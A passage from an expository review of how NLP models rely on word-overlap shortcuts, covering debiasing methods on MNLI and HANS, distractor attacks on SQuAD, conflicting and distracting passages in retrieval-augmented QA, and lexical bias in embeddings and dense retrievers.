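In standard training, a model can lower its loss by learning the shortcut. When its predictions are multiplied by those of a model that already uses the shortcut, learning it too counts the shortcut twice, which makes the combined model overconfident and raises the loss.

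The multiplication follows from Bayes' rule if the shortcut features $s$ and the rest of the pair $r$ are independent once the label is known:

$$p(c\mid s,r)\;\propto\;\frac{p(c\mid s)\,p(c\mid r)}{p(c)}$$

MNLI's labels are equally common, so $p(c)$ is constant and can be ignored. The shortcut model supplies $p(c\mid s)$, so training pushes the main model towards $p(c\mid r)$, the probability of the label given everything except the shortcut.

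The independence assumption often fails, and Clark and colleagues tested what happens when it does. They added two tokens to each hypothesis, one that usually indicated the label and one that showed when the first was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the shortcut model in the unreliable cases. This overcorrected: when the first token was random, the main model gave the label it indicated an average probability of 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored the token would give it 33%. A variant that learns how much to trust the shortcut model on each item avoided this, at 34.5%, but it helped less on HANS.

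Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS as a whole from 62.4% to 67.9%, but lowered its accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. A simpler method weights each training pair by one minus the shortcut model's probability for the right label. In the example above, the weights would be 0.2 and 0.9, the same ratio as in the product. This method did slightly better, reaching 69.2% on HANS and losing 0.7 points on MNLI. Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs, so the gap between the two methods may be noise.

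Another drawback of both methods is that the model learns less from the pairs that the shortcut already solves, many of which could have taught it something else about language. Clark and colleagues point out that this effectively shrinks the training set.

### Larger models and longer training

Bandel and colleagues asked how much of the problem goes away without any special method. They fine-tuned models of different sizes on MNLI for one or six epochs (passes through the training data) and tested them on the overlap part of HANS. They repeated each training run six times with different settings and reported the median.

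| Model | Epochs | MNLI | Rule is right | Rule fails | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 |
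| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.2 |

RoBERTa-large nearly solved this part of HANS without any information about the shortcut or extra counterexamples in its training. Its MNLI score rose by only 1.5 points between the first epoch and the sixth. Stopping training when that score levelled off would have produced a model that relied much more on the shortcut.

BERT-base's HEUR score fell furthest, from 93.7 to 18.5, but the drop is mostly misleading. Its average accuracy over the two halves rose only from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to about 53%. After six epochs it answered "entailment" less often but wasn't much better at telling the two kinds of item apart. BERT-large and both RoBERTa models did improve, since they gained far more on one half than they lost on the other.

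PAWS was much harder. The best model, ELECTRA-large after six epochs, scored 93.7% on the paraphrases but only 42.0% on the pairs with different meanings. Larger models didn't reliably have lower HEUR scores. After six epochs, RoBERTa-large's score was slightly worse than RoBERTa-base's (70.9 compared with 68.2). These models trained only on Quora pairs. Zhang and colleagues got 85.0% from plain BERT when they included PAWS examples in training, which suggests that the other models mainly lacked the right data.

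Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models learn better from rare cases, such as the few MNLI pairs that contradict the rule. As evidence, they compared how well models predicted 3,000 new sentences before any fine-tuning. The large versions' perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 4% to 8% lower than the base versions' on common kinds of sentence and 15% to 33% lower on unusual ones. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that the large models learned from those MNLI pairs.

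### ALSQA: questions that share words with a passage

Bandel and colleagues also built a test that is closer to a relevance judgment. ALSQA (Analyzing Lexically Similar QA) has 365 questions, each with a passage, and about half of the passages contain the answer. Crowd workers rewrote questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, to share more words with their passages. The rewrites had to keep the original meaning, and unanswerable questions had to stay unanswerable for the same reason. When counting shared words, the researchers ignored function words and names, and treated forms such as "shrink" and "shrank" as the same word.

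One passage describes how American cars got smaller in the late 1970s. It mentions vehicle categories, the year 1977 and Chrysler, but it does not contain the answer to the question "What vehicle category did Chrysler change to in 1977?". A model that only checks for the question's words would classify the question as answerable.

| Model | Epochs | SQuAD 2.0 | Answerable | Unanswerable | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
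| ELECTRA-base | 1 | 83.5% | 90.8% | 53.7% | 37.1 |
| ELECTRA-base | 6 | 83.5% | 90.5% | 54.6% | 35.9 |
| ELECTRA-large | 1 | 90.3% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 18.1 |
| ELECTRA-large | 6 | 91.0% | 91.1% | 72.3% | 18.8 |

The larger model was clearly better, but training for five more epochs made almost no difference to either model. Bandel and colleagues found that ELECTRA-large relied on the shortcut much more halfway through the first epoch than later, so it may have finished improving early. It still accepted more than a quarter of the passages that had the right words but no answer. That figure comes from 174 unanswerable questions, so its margin of error is about seven percentage points.

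The shortcut was weaker here than on HANS after one epoch, perhaps because SQuAD 2.0 already includes many unanswerable questions written to fit their passages. These questions provide far more counterexamples in training than MNLI does.

### How the corrections compare

Fixes are hard to compare across papers because even the untreated model's score varies. BERT-base trained on MNLI averaged about 55% on HANS in McCoy and colleagues' experiment and 62.4% in Clark and colleagues'. That difference is larger than the gain Clark and colleagues got from product of experts. *UNMASK* provides a fairer comparison because it applies several fixes to the same models, with three training runs each.

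*UNMASK* also finds the shortcuts automatically. GPT-4o proposes superficial patterns from unlabelled training pairs, such as more than half of the words overlapping, and writes each as a line of code that can check any pair. Statistical tests select the patterns associated with a particular label. GPT-4o then edits pairs to remove a pattern while preserving the right answer, and the pattern counts as a shortcut if the classifier's prediction shifts. On MNLI, this process selected ten patterns, three of them forms of word overlap. BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six.

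The next table shows accuracy on the HANS items where each heuristic fails, then accuracy on all of HANS.

| Model | Correction | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 52.4% |
| BERT | Product of experts | 54.3% | 15.3% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| BERT | Product of experts with reweighting | 55.5% | 19.3% | 34.7% | 65.0% |
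| BERT | Erasing the shortcut's directions | 50.2% | 35.8% | 34.3% | 57.3% |
| RoBERTa | None | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa | Product of experts | 88.4% | 36.4% | 52.0% | 78.0% |
| RoBERTa | Product of experts with reweighting | 90.2% | 39.8% | 55.2% | 78.6% |

Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the overlap items from 9.5% to 54.3%. But the standard deviation between runs was 19 points, so a single training run could easily produce a model with 40% or 70% accuracy. On the subsequence items, BERT stayed far below chance after every correction. RoBERTa reached about 40% on them at best with the methods that kept its overall accuracy. GPT-4 was also weakest on these items.

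Both versions of product of experts kept BERT's MNLI accuracy within 1.2 points of the original. Erasing, which removes the directions in the model's internal vectors that correspond to the shortcuts, lowered it by about 15 points. The corrected models may also lose some accuracy on other tasks. When *UNMASK* applied the inference models to sorting news stories by topic, without further training, BERT with product of experts scored about 6 points lower than plain BERT. However, the runs varied by 5 to 8 points, so this is weak evidence.

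Switching to RoBERTa helped more than correcting BERT. Untreated RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS, compared with 65.0% for the best corrected BERT. The BERT baseline may have been undertrained. Its training ran for five epochs, but the batches were so large that this amounted to fewer than 2,000 weight updates. Bandel and colleagues' results suggest that longer training could have removed some of its reliance on overlap. They recommend comparing any new correction with a large, fully trained model, and I think they're right.

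Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, try to avoid specifying the shortcut in advance. They find the words that most influence an ordinary model's prediction, then train a second model on those words alone. If the second model is confident, the pair probably contains a shortcut. They train the final model on the full pairs, with an added penalty when masking the influential words changes its prediction. They mask these words more often in pairs that probably contain a shortcut.

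This raised BERT's HANS score from 62.4% to 68.6% with no loss on MNLI. Li and colleagues list ten HANS results for different corrections, many taken from earlier papers, and eight fall between 67.4% and 68.7%. The methods differ mainly in how much they lower the MNLI score, from not at all to almost 4 points. On PAWS, their method raised BERT's score from 33.5% to 41.8%, far below the 85.0% that Zhang and colleagues got by adding counterexamples.

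### Which fixes need to know the shortcut?

Most of these experiments used classifiers with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. One recent method works on larger models, but it needs a description of the shortcut. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write one instruction that states the right approach and another that states the misleading one. Training rewards the model for giving the right answer under the first instruction and penalizes it for giving the same answer under the second. At test time the model gets neither instruction.

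In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model diagnosed patients from written cases. Some cases included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time in training and always wrong in the test. Accuracy on the misleading cases was 37.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, 45.2% with the new method, and 20.7% with both instructions in the training prompt but no penalty. Gao and colleagues did not test word overlap, but the overlap rule is easy to put into words.

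| Fix | Must the shortcut be known beforehand? | Largest models tested on word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Adding counterexamples | Yes | 14 billion parameters, in the *C2PO* experiments |
| Product of experts | Yes, unless a search like *UNMASK* finds it | BERT-base and RoBERTa-base |
| Masking influential words | No | BERT-base |
| Larger models, longer training | No | RoBERTa-large and ELECTRA-large |
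| Filtering out solvable pairs | Only for the rules in the prompt | Not tested as a training method |
| Contrasting instructions | Yes | Not tested |

Needing to know the shortcut is a minor obstacle for relevance judgments, because search systems already compute a score from shared words alone. One such score, BM25, could serve as the shortcut model in a product of experts. Counterexamples are also easier to find than for sentence inference, because a keyword search returns plenty of them, though someone still has to separate them from the passages that do answer the query.

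## Question answering: distractor sentences and persuasive passages

The ALSQA tests showed that models often accept a passage that has a question's words but no answer. Five years earlier, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had deliberately added such text to passages from SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The model has to find each answer, which is a run of words in the paragraph.

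Their main method, AddSent, turns the question itself into a distractor:

1. Software changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The software picks a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
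3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

AddSent puts the finished sentence at the end of the paragraph. The sentence repeats four of the question's seven words, but it is about a different company and market, so the right answer stays the same. Most questions yield several versions of the sentence, and AddSent keeps the one that lowers the tested model's score the most.

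Sixteen published models averaged an F1 score of 75.4 on the original paragraphs and 36.4 after a distractor sentence was added. F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. Human scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from scoring each question on the worst result from several versions, which also counts ordinary mistakes. When one version was chosen at random instead, people scored 89.2 and the models averaged about 47.

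Jia and Liang studied four of the models more closely. When one of these switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The models did better on short questions, where changing one word removes more of the overlap.

The best evidence that the question's words lowered the scores comes from two other attacks, which added ten words of gibberish. A search program tried words in each position and kept those that lowered the model's score most. When it could choose from common words and the question's words, the four models' average score fell from 75.7 to 6.7. When it could use only common words, the average fell to 46.1. Including the question's words therefore made the attack much stronger, although gibberish without them also lowered scores considerably.

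### Why training on distractors failed at first

Jia and Liang then added AddSent sentences to the training data of BiDAF, one of the four models. This seemed to work until they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used new fake answers. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, repeated the experiment with a stronger model, BSAE, and tried more varied distractors. They put each training distractor at a random place in the paragraph and drew its fake answer from all SQuAD answers of the right type.

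| Model | Training data | Original paragraphs | Distractor at the end | Distractor at the start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | SQuAD | 75.8 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| BiDAF | SQuAD and AddSent | 75.1 | 70.4 | 39.2 |
| BSAE | SQuAD | 84.7 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| BSAE | SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 46.9 |
| BSAE | SQuAD and varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.1 |

The models trained on AddSent had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence. Moving the distractor to the start, with the old fake answers, cut BSAE's score from 79.6 to 52.0. BERT had failed in much the same way on the passive sentences in HANS. Varying the distractor's position and the fake answers removed these cues. But Wang and Bansal built their test sentences with the AddSent recipe, so their results don't show that the model would resist a distractor built in another way.

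Later models did better without any such training. *Models in the Loop* (2021) reports AddSent scores of 73.7 for BERT-large, 82.4 for RoBERTa-large and 85.0 for ELECTRA-large, all trained only on SQuAD. ELECTRA-large still scored 9 points lower than on the original paragraphs, but the 2017 models had lost 39 points on average. Model size seems to matter, as it did for sentence pairs. In *Power in Numbers* (2024), one added sentence halved ELECTRA-Small's score. Training with one distractor per paragraph again generalized poorly, but training with several made the model more robust.

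### Questions that share few words with the passage

While AddSent produces false matches, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, studied passages that word the answer differently from the question. They measured overlap as the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage, which is in effect the overlap coefficient. One SQuAD question asks, "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?" Its passage calls the iPod a respected entertainment device that has also gained acceptance in business. Only 4 of the question's 14 words occur in the passage, an overlap of 0.29. BERT-base answered "entertainment", the use that the question rules out.

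Shinoda and colleagues called a question hard if its overlap was 0.3 or less. BERT did worse on these questions. For BERT-base, the gap was 8.4 points on the validation set but only 2.3 on the test set. The scores imply that hard questions make up only about 5% of the validation set and 7% of the test set, so a model can do poorly on them and still score well overall.

Having a model write more training questions may not correct this. Shinoda and colleagues found that four question generators all produced questions with even higher overlap than the SQuAD questions they were trained on. Developers judge generators by how closely their questions match human-written ones, and SQuAD's questions mostly reuse the passage's words, so a generator can score well by copying words from the passage.

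The harm to the answering models was less consistent. Shinoda and colleagues trained two sizes of BERT with questions from each generator, which gives 16 comparisons on hard questions across the validation and test sets. The percentage of exactly right answers fell in nine and rose in seven. With BERT-large, the generated questions also lowered every score on high-overlap questions, where more overlap in training should have helped, so poor question quality was probably part of the problem.

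Their own, much simpler method was to take each SQuAD training question and swap the words it shared with the passage for dictionary synonyms, leaving function words alone. For example, "What is heresy mainly at odds with?" became "What is heterodoxy mainly at odds with?" This produced 70,000 new questions, while the generators produced between 432,000 and 1.2 million. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

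| Model | Training questions | Validation: low overlap | Validation: high overlap | Test: low overlap | Test: high overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | SQuAD | 72.3% | 80.7% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| BERT-base | SQuAD and synonym versions | 73.5% | 80.3% | 73.6% | 73.1% |
| BERT-large | SQuAD | 78.7% | 87.1% | 77.9% | 79.3% |
| BERT-large | SQuAD and synonym versions | 81.4% | 86.5% | 78.4% | 77.9% |

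All four low-overlap scores rose, and BERT-base now answered the iPod question correctly. The gains are small for sets of perhaps 500 to 800 questions, so the rise across all four scores is better evidence than any single gain. However, BERT-large scored lower on the far more common high-overlap questions, and its overall test score fell by 1.3 points. Some synonyms were also clumsy, such as "text file" for "documents" in one question. A language model that paraphrased whole questions might avoid the drop in scores, but Shinoda and colleagues did not test one.

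### Which of two conflicting pages does a model follow?

SQuAD gives the model one paragraph that contains the answer, whereas retrieval-augmented generation gives it several passages that may disagree. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied such disagreements with ConflictingQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "is aspartame linked to cancer", on which real web pages take opposite sides.

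GPT-4 wrote the questions. Wan and colleagues turned each into a positive and a negative statement, searched Google for both and took up to 20 pages per search. They kept a page only if GPT-4 and Claude Instant agreed on which side it took. From each remaining page they extracted the 512-token passage whose embedding was most similar to the question's. For LLaMA-2 Chat, one of the five models they tested, this left 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

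The model then answered the question using only one "yes" paragraph and one "no" paragraph. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. Every paragraph in the analysis was paired with at least five opposing paragraphs, and each pair was presented in both orders.

A paragraph's win rate rose with its embedding similarity to the question for every model except GPT-4. It also rose with word overlap, but less strongly. The overlap measure was crude, though, since it recorded only the longest run of words the paragraph shared with the question. Win rates had no clear relation to how readable a paragraph was or how varied its vocabulary.

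Correlations like these can mislead, because a page that is similar to the question may also contain better arguments. Wan and colleagues therefore had Claude Instant edit the paragraphs and measured how the win rate changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, did no better than the control and sometimes worse. Edits that made the text more similar to the question raised the win rate substantially.

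Some of those edits could have worked for legitimate reasons. One added a sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious, which should help any reader. The cleaner test put "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself at the top. This addition, which a website owner could make in a minute, gives no evidence for either side, but it also raised the win rate substantially.

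Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance and largely ignore features that people use to judge credibility. Their finding covers features of the writing, but their models never saw page addresses or publication dates. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested explicit source labels on 13 open models. They wrote pairs of tables about fictional people, places and things, with the two tables in each pair disagreeing on one fact, and attributed each table to an invented source. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Source labels can therefore affect a model's choice between two equally relevant texts.

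But Schuster and colleagues could reverse that preference by repeating the claim from the less credible source. A fine-tuning method they developed removed up to 79.2% of the repetition effect and preserved at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

### How much harm do useless passages do?

A passage can cause errors without arguing for the wrong answer, as the experiment with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat showed. Other experiments have looked at which useless passages cause errors.

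Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a model a question and one useless passage, with instructions to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. For a question $q$ and a passage $p$, the distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

A model may also answer because it learned the fact in training, which raises the score for every passage, so Amiraz and colleagues mainly use the measure to compare passages for the same question. They found that different models largely agreed on which passages were distracting. The useless passages that a retriever ranked highest were also the most distracting to the answering model, and when a re-ranker was added, the top-ranked ones were even more distracting.

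They then put a useful passage and a useless one in the same prompt. With the useful passage alone, Llama-3.3-70B answered 81.1% of the questions correctly. A weak distractor (a score below 0.2) lowered this to 80.1%, and a hard one (above 0.8) to 75.2%. Across seven models, hard distractors lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points.

Adding passages also makes the prompt longer, which could itself cause errors. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) held the length constant. Each prompt contained 20 snippets of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the top results of a BM25 search for the question. In the easier version, 15 of the 19 came from far down the ranking. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

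| Model | Answer snippet only | Hard version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

Since BM25 ranks by shared words, this is close to a direct test of word overlap. Replacing most of the high-overlap snippets recovered about a fifth of Phi-2's loss and somewhat less of Qwen's. The remaining loss could come from the four high-overlap snippets that were left or from the extra length. Qwen's gain could be due to chance, and it vanished with 80-word snippets. However, a measure that gives partial credit showed a clearer gain with the 50-word snippets. In a separate test, distractors from a dense retriever hurt Qwen about as much as those from BM25, which suggests that the harm is not specific to passages found by matching words.

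The filter removed snippets that contained the exact answer but could miss an answer phrased in other words. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), a study of longer inputs, used a language model to check its BM25 distractors for paraphrased answers as well.

Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B are small, but in *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models from 2025 that reason before answering. They added either a random document or a misleading passage that a language model had written for that question, and removed passages that would help with the answer. Each cell gives the scores with no distractor, a random document and a misleading passage, in that order.

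| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 / 65.1 / 64.0 | 84.0 / 81.0 / 33.0 | 87.3 / 85.0 / 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 / 51.2 / 41.4 | 70.0 / 41.0 / 63.3 | 80.0 / 69.0 / 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 / 53.4 / 37.6 | 77.0 / 74.0 / 72.4 | 85.0 / 74.0 / 64.3 |

Strong models can lose many points to distracting text, but the pattern is erratic. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 51 points to misleading passages on MultihopRAG and less than 2 on SealQA. On MultihopRAG, a random document hurt DeepSeek-R1 far more than a misleading passage did. This does not fit a simple rule that closer passages do more harm.

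Lee and colleagues report that accuracy falls and reasoning gets longer as distractors become more similar to the question. But they pooled random documents, old chats and purpose-written passages before sorting them by similarity. The most similar group probably consists mainly of passages written to mislead, so the content of those passages may also contribute to the trend.

### Training models to cope with distracting passages

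Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages. In half the examples, one passage was useful and the other four were the most distracting they could find. In the other half, all five were distracting. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, which was not part of the training data.

| Fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B | A useful passage in the prompt | No useful passage |
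|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 39.8% |
| Ordinary search results | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| Highly distracting passages | 87.0% | 68.9% |

Nearly all of the benefit came when no passage was useful and the model had to rely on what it already knew. This helps with trivia, but it would help less with a company's private documents, which the model knows nothing about.

Lee and colleagues had less success with fine-tuning, which lowered eight of the nine question-answering scores with misleading passages across three reasoning models. They attribute this to the models losing skills they had before. All nine scores rose with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for right answers and for quoting or paraphrasing the helpful information in the prompt. Many scores were still low, however. On MultihopRAG with misleading passages, Qwen3-4B improved from 29.0 to 32.0, compared with 73.8 with random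 documents before the training.

### A rival explanation: the class of the answer

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, explain errors from irrelevant text without relying on shared words. They put one unrelated sentence before an incomplete statement of fact and had the model complete the statement. Llama-3 8B completed "The original language of A Secret was" with "French", but it answered "Japanese" when the statement came after "Honda Civic, produced by Honda", which has no words in common with it.

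In their account, the statement determines what class of answer the model gives, here a language. The model then picks a feature of the unrelated sentence that fits this class, Honda's home country, and combines the two into "Japanese". They tested this on 39 kinds of fact. Llama-3 8B's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but 38.3% of its answers changed, including many that were already wrong.

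To test this account, they checked 500 answers that entered a model's top three only after the unrelated sentence was added. Of these, 71.0% belonged to the right class and also drew on a feature of that sentence. The sample excluded answers that the model had already ranked as likely, so the account does not necessarily explain 71% of all errors.

Evidence from inside the model also supports this account. In Llama-3 8B, the earlier layers favored a class word such as "languages", and specific languages overtook it only in later layers. Cheng and colleagues then blocked the model's access to the unrelated sentence in two layers, using 1,000 cases in which that sentence had determined the answer. In 465 of them, the model switched to an answer based on the question. Blocking access in two random layers had a weaker effect on the answers' probabilities. The unrelated sentence determined the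 top answer about as often in the 70-billion-parameter model (24% of cases) as in the 8-billion-parameter one (25%). These were all base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so chat models may behave differently.

The class account explains the Honda example, which word overlap cannot. It may also explain which passages distracted models most in Amiraz and colleagues' experiments. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of useless passage. Passages that discussed a related topic without suggesting an answer were the least distracting, and those that suggested a wrong answer with a word like "may" were the most. All four kinds stay close to the question's topic, but only some offer an answer of the right class. The passages also differed in wording, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of answer class. In one example, about a film that featured the song "On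 the Road Again", only the distracting passage repeated the song's title.

Word overlap explains two of these results better than answer type does. Gibberish lowered accuracy much more when it could include the question's words, and models' answers agreed with a paragraph more often after Wan and colleagues put the question at the top, which added no new answer of any type. AddSent does not separate the two explanations, because its sentences contain both the question's words and a fake answer of the right type.

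In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), changing one retrieved document to conflict with the answer cut a model's accuracy on medical questions from 35.1% to 22.8%. On other questions, changing the document to a negated statement often raised accuracy. *Sieve and Sage* suggests that the model was relying on both shared words and its own knowledge, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

The two accounts are compatible, because shared words may influence which passage a model uses, while the class of the answer influences what it takes from that passage. Testing this would require four sets of distractors, one for each combination of including or omitting the question's words and including or omitting a wrong answer of the right class. None of these studies varied the two factors independently.

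## Embeddings and dense retrievers: shared words against meaning

The passages that distract an answering model usually come from a retriever. A dense retriever compares only embeddings, so in principle it could rank the canine passage in the grape example higher than the vineyard passage. Two recent sets of experiments, one comparing single sentences and the other whole documents, tested how far embeddings depend on meaning.

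### The triplet test

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used sets of three sentences, or triplets. Each triplet has an anchor, a paraphrase that keeps the anchor's meaning, and a distractor that keeps much of its wording but means something else. For example:

- Anchor: "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- Paraphrase: "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
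- Distractor: "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

The anchor and the distractor share six of their eight distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.75. The anchor and the paraphrase share three of nine, or 0.33. A model that relies on shared words will therefore match the anchor with the distractor.

A model passes a triplet if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The success rate is the share of triplets it passes:

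$$\text{SR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\text{dist}(a_i,p_i)<\min\{\text{dist}(a_i,d_i),\ \text{dist}(p_i,d_i)\}\Big]$$

$N$ is the number of triplets, and $a_i$, $p_i$ and $d_i$ are the anchor, paraphrase and distractor of triplet $i$. The bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Rizwan and colleagues scaled every embedding to length 1 before measuring distances. The squared distance is then $2-2\cos$, so the closest pair is also the pair with the highest cosine similarity. Embeddings that placed sentences at random would score about one third, because each of the three distances would be equally likely to be the smallest.

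The triplets came from two datasets. CounterFact consists of short statements of fact, and its distractors make the same kind of statement about someone or something else. Rizwan and colleagues sampled 5,000 of its items and made 25 comparisons for each. They used only the text of SugarCrepe++, which has 4,752 image captions. Its distractors change a caption in five ways.

| Change | In the anchor | In the distractor |
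|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | Clocks on a wall | Clocks on a ceiling |
| Replace an attribute | Open pizza boxes | Closed pizza boxes |
| Replace a relation | Motorcycle inside a building | Motorcycle outside a building |
| Swap two objects | Child holds a spoon, looks at a cupcake | Child holds a cupcake, looks at a spoon |
| Swap an attribute | Brown water from a hydrant | Water from a brown hydrant |

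The tests covered Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. They also covered two models trained specifically to produce embeddings, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a KaLM model built on Gemma 3.

The two embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, but this is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. In one triplet, the anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The distractor shares two words with the anchor, while the paraphrase shares three, including both parts of the name, so a model that matched only names would pass.

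The embedding models did much worse on SugarCrepe++. They did best when the distractor changed the main object, and they struggled when it changed only an attribute or a relation. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that training for similarity teaches a model the easiest distinction available, which is often a difference in names or other prominent words. The open and closed pizza boxes illustrate a serious problem for search. A query can depend on a single word, such as "before" or "after", and a passage with the opposite word may score higher than one that matches the query's meaning in different words.

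### What the layers show

A language model passes text through layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token. Rizwan and colleagues made a sentence embedding from every layer, either by averaging the token vectors or by taking the last token's vector. People who rely on such embeddings often assume that later layers reflect meaning more and wording less.

With averaged vectors, the success rate of the pretrained and instruction-tuned models often dipped around the middle layers and then recovered. The two versions of a model had similar scores up to that point. In later layers, the instruction-tuned version improved faster, but failures on SugarCrepe++ remained common even in the upper layers. Rizwan and colleagues infer that models acquire most of their sensitivity to wording in pretraining and that later tuning mainly changes the upper layers. The comparison covers only two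 model families, but it is fair within each because the tuned version starts from the pretrained one.

Averaging over all tokens generally gave better embeddings than taking the last token, especially on CounterFact. Changing the instruction before the text had almost no effect on the averaged embeddings of the one model tested, so a poorly chosen instruction probably doesn't explain the failures.

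They trained token-identity probes to find out whether the failures occur where the model still stores the exact words. A probe is a small classifier that takes one token's vector from one layer and predicts which token it was. The language model stays frozen, so a good score means the vector still contains the token's identity in a form that is easy to read out.

The probes did very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle layers, then partly recovered before getting worse again near the end. The triplet test also had the most failures in the middle layers, so easy access to the exact words cannot fully explain the overlap errors.

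Tests of meaning help explain this. Rizwan and colleagues ran each layer's embeddings on MTEB, a large collection of embedding tasks. Scores on retrieval, classification and sentence similarity also stagnated or fell in the middle layers. The embeddings in those layers seem to have lost some information about wording before they represent meaning well. The best layer was usually one of the last few, though not always the final one.

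Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the probes. The probes measure what can be recovered from a vector, so they don't show what causes the errors. They are also linear, so they would miss words that the middle layers store nonlinearly.

The same weakness affects software that scores summaries. BERTScore rates a summary by comparing the embeddings of its words with those of another text. Rizwan and colleagues used a language model to write, for each document, a text that used the document's vocabulary but did not summarize it. BERTScore rated this text at least as highly as the human-written summary on 64% of the documents. BARTScore, which instead uses the probability a language model assigns to the text, did so on 20%.

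### ColDeR: documents that differ in one respect

The triplet test measures distances between sentences of similar length. A retriever compares a short query with longer documents, so length, position and repetition can also affect the score. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) separated these influences with a diagnostic set called ColDeR.

They started from Re-DocRED, a collection of articles in which each annotated fact has a subject, a relation and an object. One fact links Albert Einstein to the University of Zurich by the relation "educated at". Each relation has a template that turns a fact into a query, here "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", and the object is the answer. They kept only queries for which a single sentence of the article, called the evidence sentence, names both the subject and the answer.

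The annotations record what each sentence mentions, so Fayyaz and colleagues could build documents from three kinds of sentences: the evidence sentence, sentences that name the subject but not the answer, and sentences that name neither. Each test used 250 queries, and for each query they made two documents that differ in one respect.

| Test | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Opens with the evidence sentence | Opens with a sentence that names the subject but not the answer |
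| Literal match | Uses the same form of the subject's name as the query | Uses another form of the name |
| Position | Has the evidence sentence at the start | Has it at the end |
| Brevity | Contains only the evidence sentence | Continues with other sentences |
| Repetition | Adds two sentences that repeat the subject's name | Adds two sentences that don't |

In every test except the first, both documents contain the answer, so relevance alone would not justify ranking either one higher.

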